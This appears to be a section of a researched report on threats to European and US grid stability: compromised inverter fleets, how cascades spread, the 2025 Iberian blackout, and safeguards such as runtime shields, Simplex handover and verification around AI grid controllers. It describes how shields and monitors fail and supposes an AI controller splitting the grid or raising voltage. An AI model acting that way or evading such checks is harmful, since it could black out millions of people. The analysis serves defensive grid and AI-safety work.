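In Poland the attackers had to damage equipment site by site, although they seem to have automated part of the work. An attacker who controlled an inverter maker's remote-access service could reach many more sites at once. Makers use these services to monitor their inverters, change settings and install new software, so the attacker could switch off a large number of inverters or change how they respond to voltage and frequency.

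*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, which the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar trade association SolarPower Europe in 2025, gives the most widely cited estimate of the power involved. According to Energy Global's *New report*, it found that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of generation could have significant implications for Europe's grid, and that over a dozen manufacturers each control significantly more than that. DNV rated three of the 14 risk areas it examined as critical and six as high.

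Installed capacity overstates how much power an attacker could remove at a given moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and when they are running at half their capacity, an attacker would need to control 6 GW of them to remove 3 GW. Some owners never connect their inverters to the internet. On an otherwise normal day, the fastest reserves should be able to absorb a loss of 3 GW.

Even after such deductions, the largest fleets could far exceed Europe's fastest reserve, which is 3 GW. PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China* reports that the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC) counts over 200 GW of European solar capacity with inverters made in China. If a tenth of it obeyed a false command while running at half capacity, Europe would lose 10 GW, more than three times the reserve. The ESMC, whose European members compete with the Chinese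 makers, goes too far when it says that Europe has "surrendered remote control" of this capacity. The inverters come from several companies, and being made in China does not put them all under one operator's control. But losing the output of one company's inverters could still exceed the reserve, even if that company had only a small share of the 200 GW.

A compromised device fleet is therefore a more plausible cause of a continental failure than a compromised control centre. The fleet controls enough power, it crosses borders, and a command takes effect before any operator can react. Relays, the droop response of other plants and load shedding would still operate, within their limits, but any droop control or voltage support that the fleet's inverters provide could be lost.

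### What a 100-billion-dollar attack would require

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that a cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that this disruption would be about 10,000 times greater than that caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

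The comparison is plausible. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion person-hours of electricity. One ten-thousandth of that is 1.68 million person-hours, or about 225,000 people without power for seven and a half hours. Accidents have come much closer to the 16.8 billion total. The 2019 blackout in Argentina and Uruguay reached up to about 660 million person-hours, roughly 400 times 1.68 million.

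GovAI considers two ways to cause a week-long blackout. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or could trigger a cascade and then prevent operators from restoring the grid. Physical damage is hard to inflict. According to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, engineers in a 2007 US government test wrecked a generator through its controls, but they had first turned off its protective equipment, and the security company Dragos doubts that the method would work outside a controlled test. A cascade alone would not be enough, because operators can usually restore power within about a day.

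The main constraint on both paths is what GovAI calls operational capacity, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single technical obstacle on either path that a clever tool could remove, so an AI that only found software flaws faster would not be enough. It would also have to take over much of the planning and coordination, or let a small group do the work of a large one.

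GovAI argues that if AI enabled people with little skill to carry out a $100 billion attack, the same AI would probably pose even more serious dangers in other fields. It adds that the most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and that fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside wartime. It is unclear how making an attack easier for them would affect the risk. GovAI therefore advises against using the scenario to trigger costly, specific safeguards. It considers attacks of around $10 billion a more useful threshold because they appear qualitatively easier.

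By GovAI's figures, a blackout costs about $143 per person per day. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people for 17 hours would cost $10 billion, although the cost per day probably rises as a blackout continues. This suggests that an attacker would have to start a very large cascade to cause that much damage, but would not have to sustain it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an even smaller scenario, in which a leading state attacker suddenly disconnects 3–5 GW of US demand and about a million customers lose power. This scenario affects a hundredth as many people as GovAI's and is much closer to past events. McDonnell (2026) notes in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but a senior energy official told him that the number of possible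 entry points is growing.

GovAI may underestimate the risk from device fleets. The constraint it describes depends on how many separate targets an attacker must compromise, and a manufacturer's remote-access service could turn hundreds of thousands of devices into a single target. That would make a cascade easier to trigger, but it would do less to keep 100 million people without power for a week, because operators could restart the grid from plants outside the fleet.

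### Which fleets the rules cover

Many cybersecurity rules depend on the size of a plant or the importance of a computer system, so they can exempt a small site whose loss would matter only if many others failed with it. In the summer of 2026, hackers linked to Iran shut down a small British power plant for four days, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*. A government source said the plant was "nowhere near" the size at which generators must by law report such incidents. Exempting one such plant is reasonable, but a fleet of 600,000 home batteries of 5 kW each could supply 3,000 MW without any site coming close to that size.

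In North America, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards divide the grid's computer systems into high, medium and low impact. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that FERC has approved stricter rules for low-impact systems, which require password protection for remote users and intrusion detection. The change is meant to reduce the risk of coordinated attacks on many such systems. But NERC's standards apply to the bulk power system, so they don't cover most rooftop panels and home batteries, which connect to local networks.

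A newer American measure, Executive Order 14421, has a similar gap. It does not apply to equipment in local distribution facilities, according to Mondaq's *Trump Executive Order Targets Foreign-Sourced Bulk-power Equipment, Expands Department Of Energy Authority* (2026). The order, which President Trump signed on 26 August 2026, allows the Department of Energy to block purchases of foreign equipment that poses an undue risk. It covers inverters, batteries, software and remote access, and the department must issue its rules by 24 December, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026).

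The EU's network code on cybersecurity requires grid operators to assess the risks to their grids, and its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products. Strategic Energy reports that the rules still focus largely on traditional, centralised infrastructure. SolarPower Europe has asked for a security layer that would monitor the commands that manufacturers and aggregators send to their devices, according to pv magazine's *SolarPower Europe calls for stronger cybersecurity measures* (2024). In 2025 the association also proposed that companies control fleets of small devices only from places with security equivalent to the EU's. This would restrict where commands come from but not how many devices one command can reach, so an attacker who broke into a European manufacturer could still misuse its whole fleet.

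In the spring of 2026 the EU stopped funding solar projects that use Chinese inverters, which could affect at least 14 GW of new capacity, or more than a fifth of annual installations, according to Kleine Zeitung's *PV-Branche sieht EU-Regeln für Wechselrichter aus China als Ausbauhürde*. Chinese makers have supplied about 70 percent of Europe's inverters in recent years, and the funding ban does not remove those already installed. A draft from September would target individual high-risk suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). An expert group that advises the European Commission wants restrictions in every part of the market, including small plug-in balcony panels, pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports. The Commission has not adopted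 the recommendation.

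## How far a cascade spreads and what stops it

A false command to a fleet of inverters could cut 10 GW from the European grid within seconds. Depending on how the rest of the grid responds, this might cause a short outage in some districts or a blackout across a whole country. A cascade can spread through falling frequency, overloaded lines or runaway voltage, and a defence that works against one of these may be useless against another.

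### Frequency, lines and voltage

When a grid loses more generation than its reserves can replace, frequency keeps falling. Generators can only run within a limited frequency band. *Project Inertia* (2023), ENTSO-E's study of how well the continent would survive a system split, assumes a band of 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. Below it, generators disconnect to avoid damage, so the shortage grows and frequency falls faster. All plants in a synchronous area share one frequency, so the collapse threatens the whole area at once.

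An overload can spread from line to line. Suppose four parallel lines, each with a limit of 900 MW, carry 700 MW each from an exporting region to an importing one. If one fails, the other three must carry 933 MW each. If that overload disconnects a second line, the last two must carry 1,400 MW each.

The loss of lines also pulls the two regions out of step. The power that flows between them is roughly

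P = P_max × sin θ

Here θ is the phase angle between the voltages of the two regions, and P_max falls with each line lost. If P_max is 5,600 MW with all four lines in service, 2,800 MW flows at an angle of 30 degrees. With three lines the angle has to widen to 42 degrees, and with two it reaches 90 degrees, where the lines carry as much power as they can. If one more line is lost, the last one cannot carry 2,800 MW at any angle. Generators in the exporting region then speed up, those in the importing region slow down, and relays disconnect the remaining connections between the regions, causing a system split.

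A fall or rise in voltage can reinforce itself. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, which lowers voltage, and some equipment then draws more current to compensate, which loads the lines further. In the other direction, if a plant that absorbs 100 MVAr disconnects because voltage is too high, the grid is left with 100 MVAr more reactive power, so voltage rises again and the next plant may disconnect. These failures start locally because reactive power does not travel far, but if enough plants disconnect, the grid's frequency can fall too.

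### Reserves and load shedding

According to the Luxembourg regulator ILR (2025), continental Europe's operators sized their fastest reserve at 3,000 MW in both directions to cover the worst combination of outages they expected. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* reports that this amount had proven sufficient in practice. A probabilistic method is now replacing the fixed rule. According to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, regulators approved the method in January 2025 and the operators added it to their common agreement that December. ENTSO-E's *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee* (2025) shows that they were still implementing it at the time. EU law still requires the reserve to cover at least the 3,000 MW incident.

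If a loss exceeds the reserve, the grid resorts to load shedding, in which relays measure frequency locally and disconnect groups of customers in steps, without waiting for a control room. The scheme in ENTSO-E's simulations, which is based on EU requirements, disconnects 5 percent of demand at 49.0 Hz and another 8 percent at each of 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 Hz, for a total of 45 percent. Each step acts 0.2 seconds after frequency falls below its threshold.

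The table applies these barriers to a grid with 1,200 GW-seconds of stored energy. The third column uses the inertia formula alone. The last column also assumes demand of 300 GW, a 2 percent drop in demand for each hertz that frequency falls (the value ENTSO-E uses), and reserves that build up by 0.1 GW per second, enough to deliver half of the 3 GW within 15 seconds.

| Sudden loss | Initial fall in frequency | Time to 49.0 Hz with no response | Time to 49.0 Hz with reserves and lower demand |
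|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW | 0.06 Hz per second | 16 seconds | Never; frequency stops falling at about 49.7 Hz |
| 10 GW | 0.21 Hz per second | 4.8 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| 30 GW | 0.63 Hz per second | 1.6 seconds | About 1.8 seconds |

Reserves can cover a 3 GW loss, which is the purpose operators buy them for. After a 10 GW loss, they would deliver only 0.8 GW before frequency fell to 49.0 Hz, and most of the extra time before that point would come from motors, which draw less power as they slow down. After a 30 GW loss, reserves make almost no difference before load shedding starts.

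The first step of load shedding would then disconnect 15 GW. After the 10 GW loss, this would leave a surplus of 5 GW, so frequency would climb above 50 Hz and plants would have to reduce their output. After the 30 GW loss, frequency would keep falling and trigger the second step, bringing the total disconnected to 39 GW.

Even load shedding that works perfectly causes a large blackout. If demand were spread evenly over 500 million people, the first step would leave about 25 million without power, and the first two steps together would leave about 65 million without it. But the high-voltage grid would still be running, and operators could reconnect customers as they found replacement power.

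### One plant or many

The reserve rule assumes that large plants seldom fail together. If each of two plants had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 114 years. Forty such plants of 250 MW each would practically never all fail in the same hour. But if one controller sends targets to all forty, a single wrong command can remove 10 GW, so the relevant probability is that of one software error.

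The danger depends heavily on how fast the plants cut their output. Suppose the forty are gas-fired plants that can lower their output by 5 percent of capacity a minute. Their combined output would fall by 500 MW a minute, so the droop reserve alone would cover the loss for six minutes, and secondary control would add to it during that time. Operators would have a chance to notice and cancel the command. Batteries and solar inverters can make the same change in about a second, leaving no more time to respond than if all forty plants had failed at once.

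A controller can also do damage without changing total generation. If it raises output by 5 GW in one region and lowers it by 5 GW in another, frequency stays at 50 Hz and neither droop control nor load shedding responds. But the lines between the regions have to carry 5 GW more. If the regions belong to different operators, their area control errors will reveal the change. If both belong to one operator, its area control error stays at zero, and only monitoring individual lines would show the problem. The loss of a single plant, by contrast, always lowers frequency.

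### System splits and direct-current links

A system split stops a cascade from spreading between the two sides, but it leaves the importing side short of power and the exporting side with an equal surplus. Each side keeps only its own reserves. If reserves were spread in proportion to demand, a fragment with 10 percent of the continent's demand would have about 300 MW to meet a shortage that could be many times larger. A small importing fragment therefore often needs load shedding to avoid a blackout, while the large remainder may be barely affected.

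Direct-current links form a more permanent boundary. A converter at one end turns alternating current into direct current, and one at the other end turns it back. The converters' settings determine how much power flows, so a fall in frequency on one side does not automatically pull more power from the other. Great Britain and the Nordic countries exchange power with the continent through these links and have their own frequencies.

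DC links don't protect a country from losing the power it imports. If Britain were importing 5 GW when the continent blacked out, all of it would stop at once. At Britain's new minimum inertia of 102 GW-seconds, frequency would start to fall at 50 × 5 / (2 × 102) = 1.2 Hz per second. A DC link can also disconnect because of a wrong protection setting, as ENTSO-E reports happened to the link between France and Spain when the Balkan grid separated from the rest of Europe's in January 2021.

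### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of continental Spain and Portugal tested most of these barriers. According to ENTSO-E, it was Europe's worst blackout in more than two decades and the first caused by overvoltage.

The Iberian blackout began on an ordinary sunny spring day. At 12:30, peninsular Spain was generating 32.4 GW, about 70 percent of it from wind and sun, according to Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout*. ENTSO-E (2025) reported soon after the blackout that Spain was scheduled to export 3,800 MW, with 2,000 MW going to Portugal, 1,000 MW to France and the rest to Morocco.

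By then, operators had already dealt with oscillations, in which power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises the panel's first report, describes two episodes. From 12:03 to 12:08, the swings mainly affected Spain and Portugal, at 0.63 cycles per second. From 12:19 to 12:22, slower swings, at 0.21 cycles per second, ran across the continent. Operators responded by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how the DC link to France operated.

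These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines now carried less power. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low. They switched the reactors manually, and only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in service by 12:32.

Other defences against high voltage were weak too, as ENTSO-E found:

- Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output instead of voltage.
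- Conventional power stations had to follow their reactive-power targets only 75 percent of the time. The rules did not specify how fast they had to respond or penalise them for falling short, and some did fall short.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish generators were free to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, so the margin was 5 kV at most.

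The fixed power factor was more dangerous when a plant's set point, the output target it follows, changed quickly. Suppose a solar plant produces 500 MW and absorbs 100 MVAr. If a new set point halves its output within seconds, it absorbs only 50 MVAr, and the grid has 50 MVAr too much. ENTSO-E found that some plants without ramp limits changed output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment.

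In the minute before 12:32:57, 208 MW of small wind and solar generation disconnected, and net demand on the local networks rose by about 317 MW, possibly because rooftop panels had also switched off. The main cascade then took less than half a minute:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnected and took 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz with 727 MW disconnected |
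| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces with 928 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started |
| 12:33:20 | The alternating-current link to Morocco disconnected |
| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France disconnected, and the Iberian system collapsed |

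The Granada transformer disconnected although the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit. Its overvoltage protection measured the 220 kV side, where the generators connect. During the incident, voltage stayed more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

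Frequency fell to 48.0 Hz, and automatic load shedding disconnected pumps and then ordinary customers. This tended to raise voltage and push more generators off the grid, though it might have worked if the only problem had been a shortage of power. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

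The DC link did not prevent the blackout on the peninsula either. It was still carrying power from Spain to France more than two seconds after the alternating-current lines had disconnected, taking power from a system that was already short of it.

Spain lost its entire load of 25,638 MW and Portugal its entire load of 5,900 MW, Digital Substation reports. Nearly 60 million people live in the two countries, and the last of them got power back after around 17 hours, according to UKERC. People therefore went without electricity for at most about 1 billion person-hours, roughly a sixteenth of the total in GovAI's scenario of a week-long blackout for 100 million people. France lost about 7 MW of load and one nuclear plant disconnected, Modern Power Systems reports, but the rest of the continent had no significant disturbance.

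ENTSO-E did not list an AI controller among the causes. UKERC reports that the Spanish operator had already identified one of the causes, the shortfall in voltage support from renewable plants, and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements. Still, an AI controller that changed the set points of many such plants at once could have raised voltage in the same way, even if it kept total generation and demand in balance.

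North Macedonia had a similar failure three weeks later. At 04:59 on 18 May 2025, overvoltage separated its 400 kV network from its 110 kV network, and the country lost about 79 percent of its load. ENTSO-E's preliminary explanation is high voltage, low consumption and very low cross-border flows. The operators in Bulgaria and Serbia recorded much less serious effects.

### Where other cascades stopped

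ENTSO-E counted five major splits of the continental area between 2003 and 2021. The table also includes India's 2012 blackout, the largest in history by number of people affected. The headcounts for Italy and India are commonly quoted estimates.

| Event | People or demand affected | How it spread | What halted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 28 September 2003 | About 56 million people | Two overloaded lines disconnected, and Italy separated with a shortage of about 6.4 GW | The split at the Italian border |
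| Continental Europe, 4 November 2006 | About 15 million people | Overloaded lines disconnected and split the area into three | Load shedding of about 17 GW in the western part |
| India, 31 July 2012 | About 620 million people | Overloaded lines disconnected, and three of five regional grids collapsed | Separation from the western grid, and DC links to the southern one |
| Turkey, 31 March 2015 | More than 70 million people | Lines failed while others were out for maintenance, and the country split in two | Separation from the rest of Europe |
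| Balkans, 8 January 2021 | Local outages in Romania | A busbar coupler in Croatia disconnected, followed by parallel lines | The split, and reserves and other automatic responses on both sides |
| Spain and Portugal, 24 July 2021 | 4.9 GW of demand | A forest fire disabled two circuits in France, and parallel lines overloaded | Load shedding on the peninsula |

Overloaded lines contributed to all of these events. ENTSO-E notes that all five European splits followed heavy transfers of power over long distances, and believes better awareness, preparation and coordination could have prevented them all. In 2003, for example, operators did not act urgently enough when parallel lines became overloaded after the first line failed.

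The 2006 split shows that losing generation can help or harm a grid, depending on where it happens. The western part was short of power, and 10.9 GW of generation disconnected there, which worsened the shortage and forced relays to shed more demand. The north-eastern part had too much power, so losing 6.2 GW of wind generation helped rebalance it. A controller that always responds to a disturbance in the same way could therefore reduce the imbalance on one side of a split but worsen it on the other.

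The Iberian Peninsula's grid separated from France's in July 2021 and again in April 2025, but it kept working only the first time. In 2021 the problem was a shortage of power, which load shedding corrected even though 3.8 GW of generation also disconnected. Load shedding could not solve the voltage problem in 2025.

India's blackout covered much more of a shared grid than any of the European ones, but it did not reach all of the synchronous area in which it began. The northern, eastern and north-eastern regions collapsed. The western region shared their frequency but survived after it separated. The southern region had its own frequency and kept running.

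### What it would take to lose a whole synchronous area

ENTSO-E assumes that a part of the grid may black out if its frequency initially changes by more than 1 Hz per second. At 2 Hz per second, frequency would fall from 49.0 to 48.0 Hz in half a second, while each step of load shedding needs 0.2 seconds to act. Relays also have trouble measuring a frequency that changes so fast.

Rearranging the inertia formula for a 50 Hz grid gives the imbalance that would cause this:

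critical imbalance = stored energy / 25

An intact continental grid would have to lose 48 GW at once with 1,200 GW-seconds, or 24 GW with 600 GW-seconds. The false command removes 10 GW, well below both values. Its effect on frequency alone would probably cause load shedding rather than a continental blackout, though it could still overload lines or disturb voltage in places.

A split lowers the imbalance needed to make frequency change faster than 1 Hz per second, because each part keeps only some of the grid's inertia. The power that had flowed between the two parts becomes a shortage in one and an equal surplus in the other. For frequency to change faster than 1 Hz per second in both, that flow in GW must exceed one twenty-fifth of the energy stored in the larger part, in GW-seconds. If a grid storing 1,200 GW-seconds splits into equal halves, the flow must exceed 24 GW. If it stores 600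 GW-seconds and splits equally, the flow must exceed 12 GW. Italy was importing about 6.4 GW when it separated in 2003.

ENTSO-E applied this test to a simplified map of the continent on which most countries are single points. It found 452 ways to divide the map in two and examined each one for every hour of a year, in six scenarios for 2030 and 2040. In 358 of the 452 divisions, the frequency in both parts changed faster than 1 Hz per second in at least one hour. ENTSO-E calls these cases "Global Severe Splits", and they are more common in the 2040 scenarios than in the 2030 ones.

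One bad hour in a year is enough for a split to count among the 358 out of 452, so the figure doesn't mean that all 358 would black out the continent. The study also doesn't estimate how likely any split is, and splitting the grid along a long border may require many lines to fail at once. But the model could also understate the risk, because it treats each part of the divided grid as a single point. This leaves out voltage problems and further overloads, which could make a part collapse even if its frequency looks safe.

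The simulations also suggest that load shedding works when frequency changes more slowly. In one scenario for 2040, frequency did not fall below 47.5 Hz in any part of the grid where it initially changed by less than 1 Hz per second. The few failures occurred where frequency rose above 51.5 Hz, in some cases because relays had shed too much demand. These results assume that relays and plants respond as modelled, but many did not in Argentina in 2019.

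More inertia could remove the worst cases. ENTSO-E calculated that an extra 445 GW-seconds, equivalent to 255 large synchronous condensers, would eliminate every Global Severe Split in its central scenario for 2030. Individual parts of the grid could still black out, but a neighbouring part would still be running and could help them restart. In January 2025, ENTSO-E followed with a proposed roadmap and a method for assessing the continent's long-term inertia needs. It had earlier warned that wide use of grid-forming inverters was unlikely before 2028.

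For an AI controller to black out all of Continental Europe by splitting the grid, enough lines would have to fail along a border between two parts that both had little inertia, while very large flows were crossing it. The controller could create some of that flow by shifting generation from one side to the other, and an attacker could wait for an hour when the rest of the flow was already there.

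## Limits and checks placed around an AI controller

A wrong decision by an AI controller harms the grid only if power plants and switches carry it out. Engineers can limit what the controller may order, check the data it uses, simulate each order before passing it on, and let a simpler program take over when the grid nears a limit. They can also test the controller before release, or prove mathematically how wrong its answers can be. All of these safeguards have gaps, and some of those gaps have already let failures of conventional automation through.

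### Fewer and smaller actions

The simplest limit is a short list of permitted actions. Zhou and colleagues' cascade controller can only disconnect one line or do nothing, and TenneT's GridOptions considers only layouts with at most three open couplers. A short list makes testing easier because engineers can simulate every action under many conditions. But a permitted action can still be dangerous at certain times. For example, opening a lightly loaded line at night may have no effect, but opening it at the evening peak could overload neighbouring lines.

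Engineers can also cap the size and speed of changes. For example, a controller might be allowed to change the output of its plants by at most 50 MW a minute, and by at most 300 MW in total without approval. Its worst decision would then remove 300 MW from the grid over six minutes. Continental Europe's droop response, at 15,000 MW per hertz, would limit the fall in frequency to 0.02 Hz.

The cap has to be in the program or device that receives the commands, where an error in the AI cannot change it. Someone also has to add up the caps, because twenty controllers with the same faulty software could each stay within 300 MW and still remove 6,000 MW together. A cap that is too strict could stop batteries from helping in an emergency, so it makes sense to cap only central commands and let each battery respond to the frequency it measures.

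### Checking the inputs

A program can check whether a measurement is plausible before the controller uses it, but the choice of check matters. In January 2019, a TenneT reading froze at 723 MW, and TenneT took 44 hours to find the fault. Real flows fluctuate constantly, so a program that flagged any reading unchanged for ten minutes would have found it much sooner. A range check would have accepted the reading because 723 MW was normal for the lines being measured, and a check for sudden jumps would have accepted it because the value never changed.

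A further check is to compare the power entering a substation with the power leaving it, which must be equal apart from small losses. If meters show 700 MW arriving and 550 MW leaving, at least one of them is wrong. An attacker who knows the grid can lower the incoming and outgoing readings by the same amount so that they still agree, so operators also need some measurements sent by a separate route.

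### Simulating each action first

A runtime shield is a separate, simpler program that checks each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. It takes the latest estimate of the grid's state, applies the action in a simulation and calculates the flow on every line. In its basic form, it rejects the action if, for any line,

simulated flow / line capacity > 1

Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 1,000 MW, carry 600 MW each, and the AI proposes to open one of them. In the simulation, the other line then carries all 1,200 MW, which is 1.2 times its rating, so the shield rejects the action.

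Doing nothing passes this test with a ratio of 0.6, yet the grid already breaks the N-1 rule because losing either line would overload the other. A stricter shield would also simulate the loss of each line after every proposed action and reject any action that left more than 1,000 MW on the two lines together. But it would then block an action that cut the total from 1,200 to 1,100 MW, even though that is an improvement. A good shield must therefore compare each action with doing nothing as well as with the limit.

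### An experiment with a shielded controller

In the April 2026 preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik tested a safety shield in the simulator Grid2Op. The reinforcement-learning controllers, trained on a 14-node grid, could either do nothing or disconnect one line. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if it would load any line above 98 percent of its capacity.

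Malik compared a single learned policy, the same kind of policy with a shield, and a two-level controller with a shield. In the two-level design, the learned part chooses a general goal for the grid's layout, and a separate layer checks that goal and carries it out. Each of the 20 test runs started with a forced line outage and lasted at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average actions rejected per run |
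|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

If each step stands for five minutes, as in the competitions that use the same simulator, the shield extended average survival from about 4 hours to 13. This is a large gain, but Malik's description of safety as a "hard invariant" does not fit the second row, where lines still reached 114 percent of capacity on average, although the shield was supposed to block anything above 98 percent. This is probably because the outage had already overloaded a line, and the shield could only reject actions, not relieve the overload.

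The shield contributed little to the best result, since it rejected an action only about once every four runs. The result must come mostly from the two-level design or its training. Malik gives no outage result for that design without a shield, so the experiment cannot separate the shield's effect from that of the design and its training.

Malik then tested the controller, without retraining, on a grid with 59 lines that it had not been trained on. The two-level controller with a shield survived all 200 steps, with an average peak loading of 87 percent. So did every other version, including the single policy without a shield, which peaked at 88 percent. The test was evidently too easy to show an advantage for either the shield or the second level. On another new grid, the full controller survived 190 steps on average, but Malik does not report results for the other versions.

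The preprint needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. It describes the shield inconsistently, in one place as a search for the nearest safe action and in another as a simple veto, and it still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures. For now, it is modest evidence that a shield helps a weak controller survive longer.

### Errors that pass through a shield

A shield can approve a dangerous action if its model of the grid is wrong. Suppose the model shows three parallel lines that can each carry 1,000 MW, but a crew has taken one out of service and nobody has updated the software. The two remaining lines carry 600 MW each. If the AI proposes to open one of them, the shield calculates that two lines will share the 1,200 MW equally and approves. The only line left then has to carry all 1,200 MW, which is 200 MW over its limit. Argentina's automatic scheme failed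 in 2019 because of the same kind of outdated model, and a shield using that model would not have detected the problem.

False measurements have a similar effect. If an attacker scales both readings down from 600 to 450 MW, the simulation predicts 900 MW on the remaining line and the shield allows the action. A shield that uses the same data source as the AI will often be wrong at the same time as the AI.

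Other effects are too fast for the simulation, or missing from it. A power flow calculation gives the state the grid settles into, but not the swings before that. Malik's shield mainly checked line loading. A shield that checked only line loading would probably have allowed the export cuts and extra lines that raised voltage before the Iberian blackout.

Actions that are each safe alone can also do harm together. Suppose a line rated at 1,000 MW carries 700 MW, and three aggregators each run a shielded controller. All three controllers simultaneously propose actions that would each add 150 MW to the line. Each shield calculates a load of 850 MW and approves, and the line ends up carrying 1,150 MW. To prevent this, the shields would have to exchange their plans, or a single program would have to approve the actions one at a time.

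A single controller can cause the same problem over time. Malik also tested a controller that chose at random among actions its shield considered safe. Even without a forced outage, it lasted only 102 steps on average. Every action passed the check, but together they gradually brought the grid to a state from which it collapsed. Looking several steps ahead would help, and Malik names this as future work, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With 21 actions per step, there are 441 sequences of two steps and about 4 million of five.

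### Handing over to a simpler controller

A shield can reject a bad action but cannot steer the grid back to safety, so the Simplex pattern adds a second controller that can. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the system in normal conditions, and a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly serves as the backup. A monitor tracks the state of the grid and switches control to the backup before the grid reaches a limit.

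The monitor must hand over to the simple controller early enough to keep the line within its limit. Suppose that limit is 1,000 MW, the complex controller can raise the flow by 50 MW a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the simple controller needs two minutes to stop a rise. In the worst case, the flow passes the threshold just after a check and rises for three more minutes, by 150 MW, so the threshold must be 850 MW. If the complex controller could raise the flow by 200 MW a minute, the threshold would have to be 400 MW, and more than half of the line's capacity would go unused. Capping the speed of change therefore lets the Simplex pattern leave much less capacity unused.

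Switching from the AI to a conventional secondary controller can disturb the grid. If the conventional controller's sum of past errors is zero while the AI has raised plant output by 400 MW, the controller may start by ordering plants to undo that increase. Engineers prevent this by continuously updating the idle controller to match the active one's output. They also set a lower threshold for returning control to the AI than for taking it away, so that the two controllers do not keep switching back and forth.

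The simple controller for frequency has to be local, because a central monitor could easily react too late. Combining a monitor with a simple controller works better for slower tasks such as redispatch.

### Proving limits in advance

A test shows how a neural network behaves in the cases that engineers try. Formal verification aims to prove how it behaves in every case within a given range. A tiny network shows the method. It sets the output y of a plant with a limit of 100 MW, based on demand x between 60 and 100 MW:

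y = 50 + 2a − 1.5b, with a = max(0, x − 70) and b = max(0, x − 80)

A verifier first calculates the range of each part: a lies between 0 and 30, and b between 0 and 20. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives y ≤ 110, which is above the plant's 100 MW limit. But a and b cannot take those values together, so this bound is too high. The verifier therefore splits the range of demand and repeats the calculation for each section. It gets y ≤ 70 for demand from 60 to 80 MW, y ≤ 90 from 80 to 90 MW, and y ≤ 95 from 90 to 100 MW. This proves that the network's output never exceeds 100 MW, although these bounds are still looser than they could be, since the true maximum is 80 MW.

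Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but a network with hundreds of such parts may need a very large number of splits. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) introduced exact worst-case guarantees for networks that predict dispatch in a simplified, linear model of the grid. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis checked whether a network stayed within generator limits on a 300-node grid in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023). Their network broke the actual limits for some combinations of demand, and they could verify it only after raising the limits by 20 percent.

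The largest case so far appears to be a 793-node grid, which Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) studied in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They used the full alternating-current equations and let demand vary between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal level. Their training method reduced errors in sample cases, as standard training does, but also reduced the calculated upper bound on the worst violation anywhere in that range.

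This lowered the proven bound on voltage violations on the 793-node grid from 53 times nominal voltage, which was too loose to be useful, to 0.35 times. Voltage could therefore stray outside its permitted range by at most 35 percent of nominal. On a 400 kV network that would be 140 kV, four times the margin above nominal that Spain allowed before its blackout. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 5 percent, so the true worst case lies between 5 and 35 percent.

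Giraud and colleagues could fully rule out overloaded lines only on a 57-node grid, and they acknowledge that the voltage bound may still be too weak for widespread use. They note that an operator can lower a generator target to its limit if it is too high, but voltages and line flows follow from physics and need stronger guarantees. On the largest grid, the safer training also reduced the match between the neural network's solution and the actual demand for active power at individual nodes from 89.5 to 84.9 percent.

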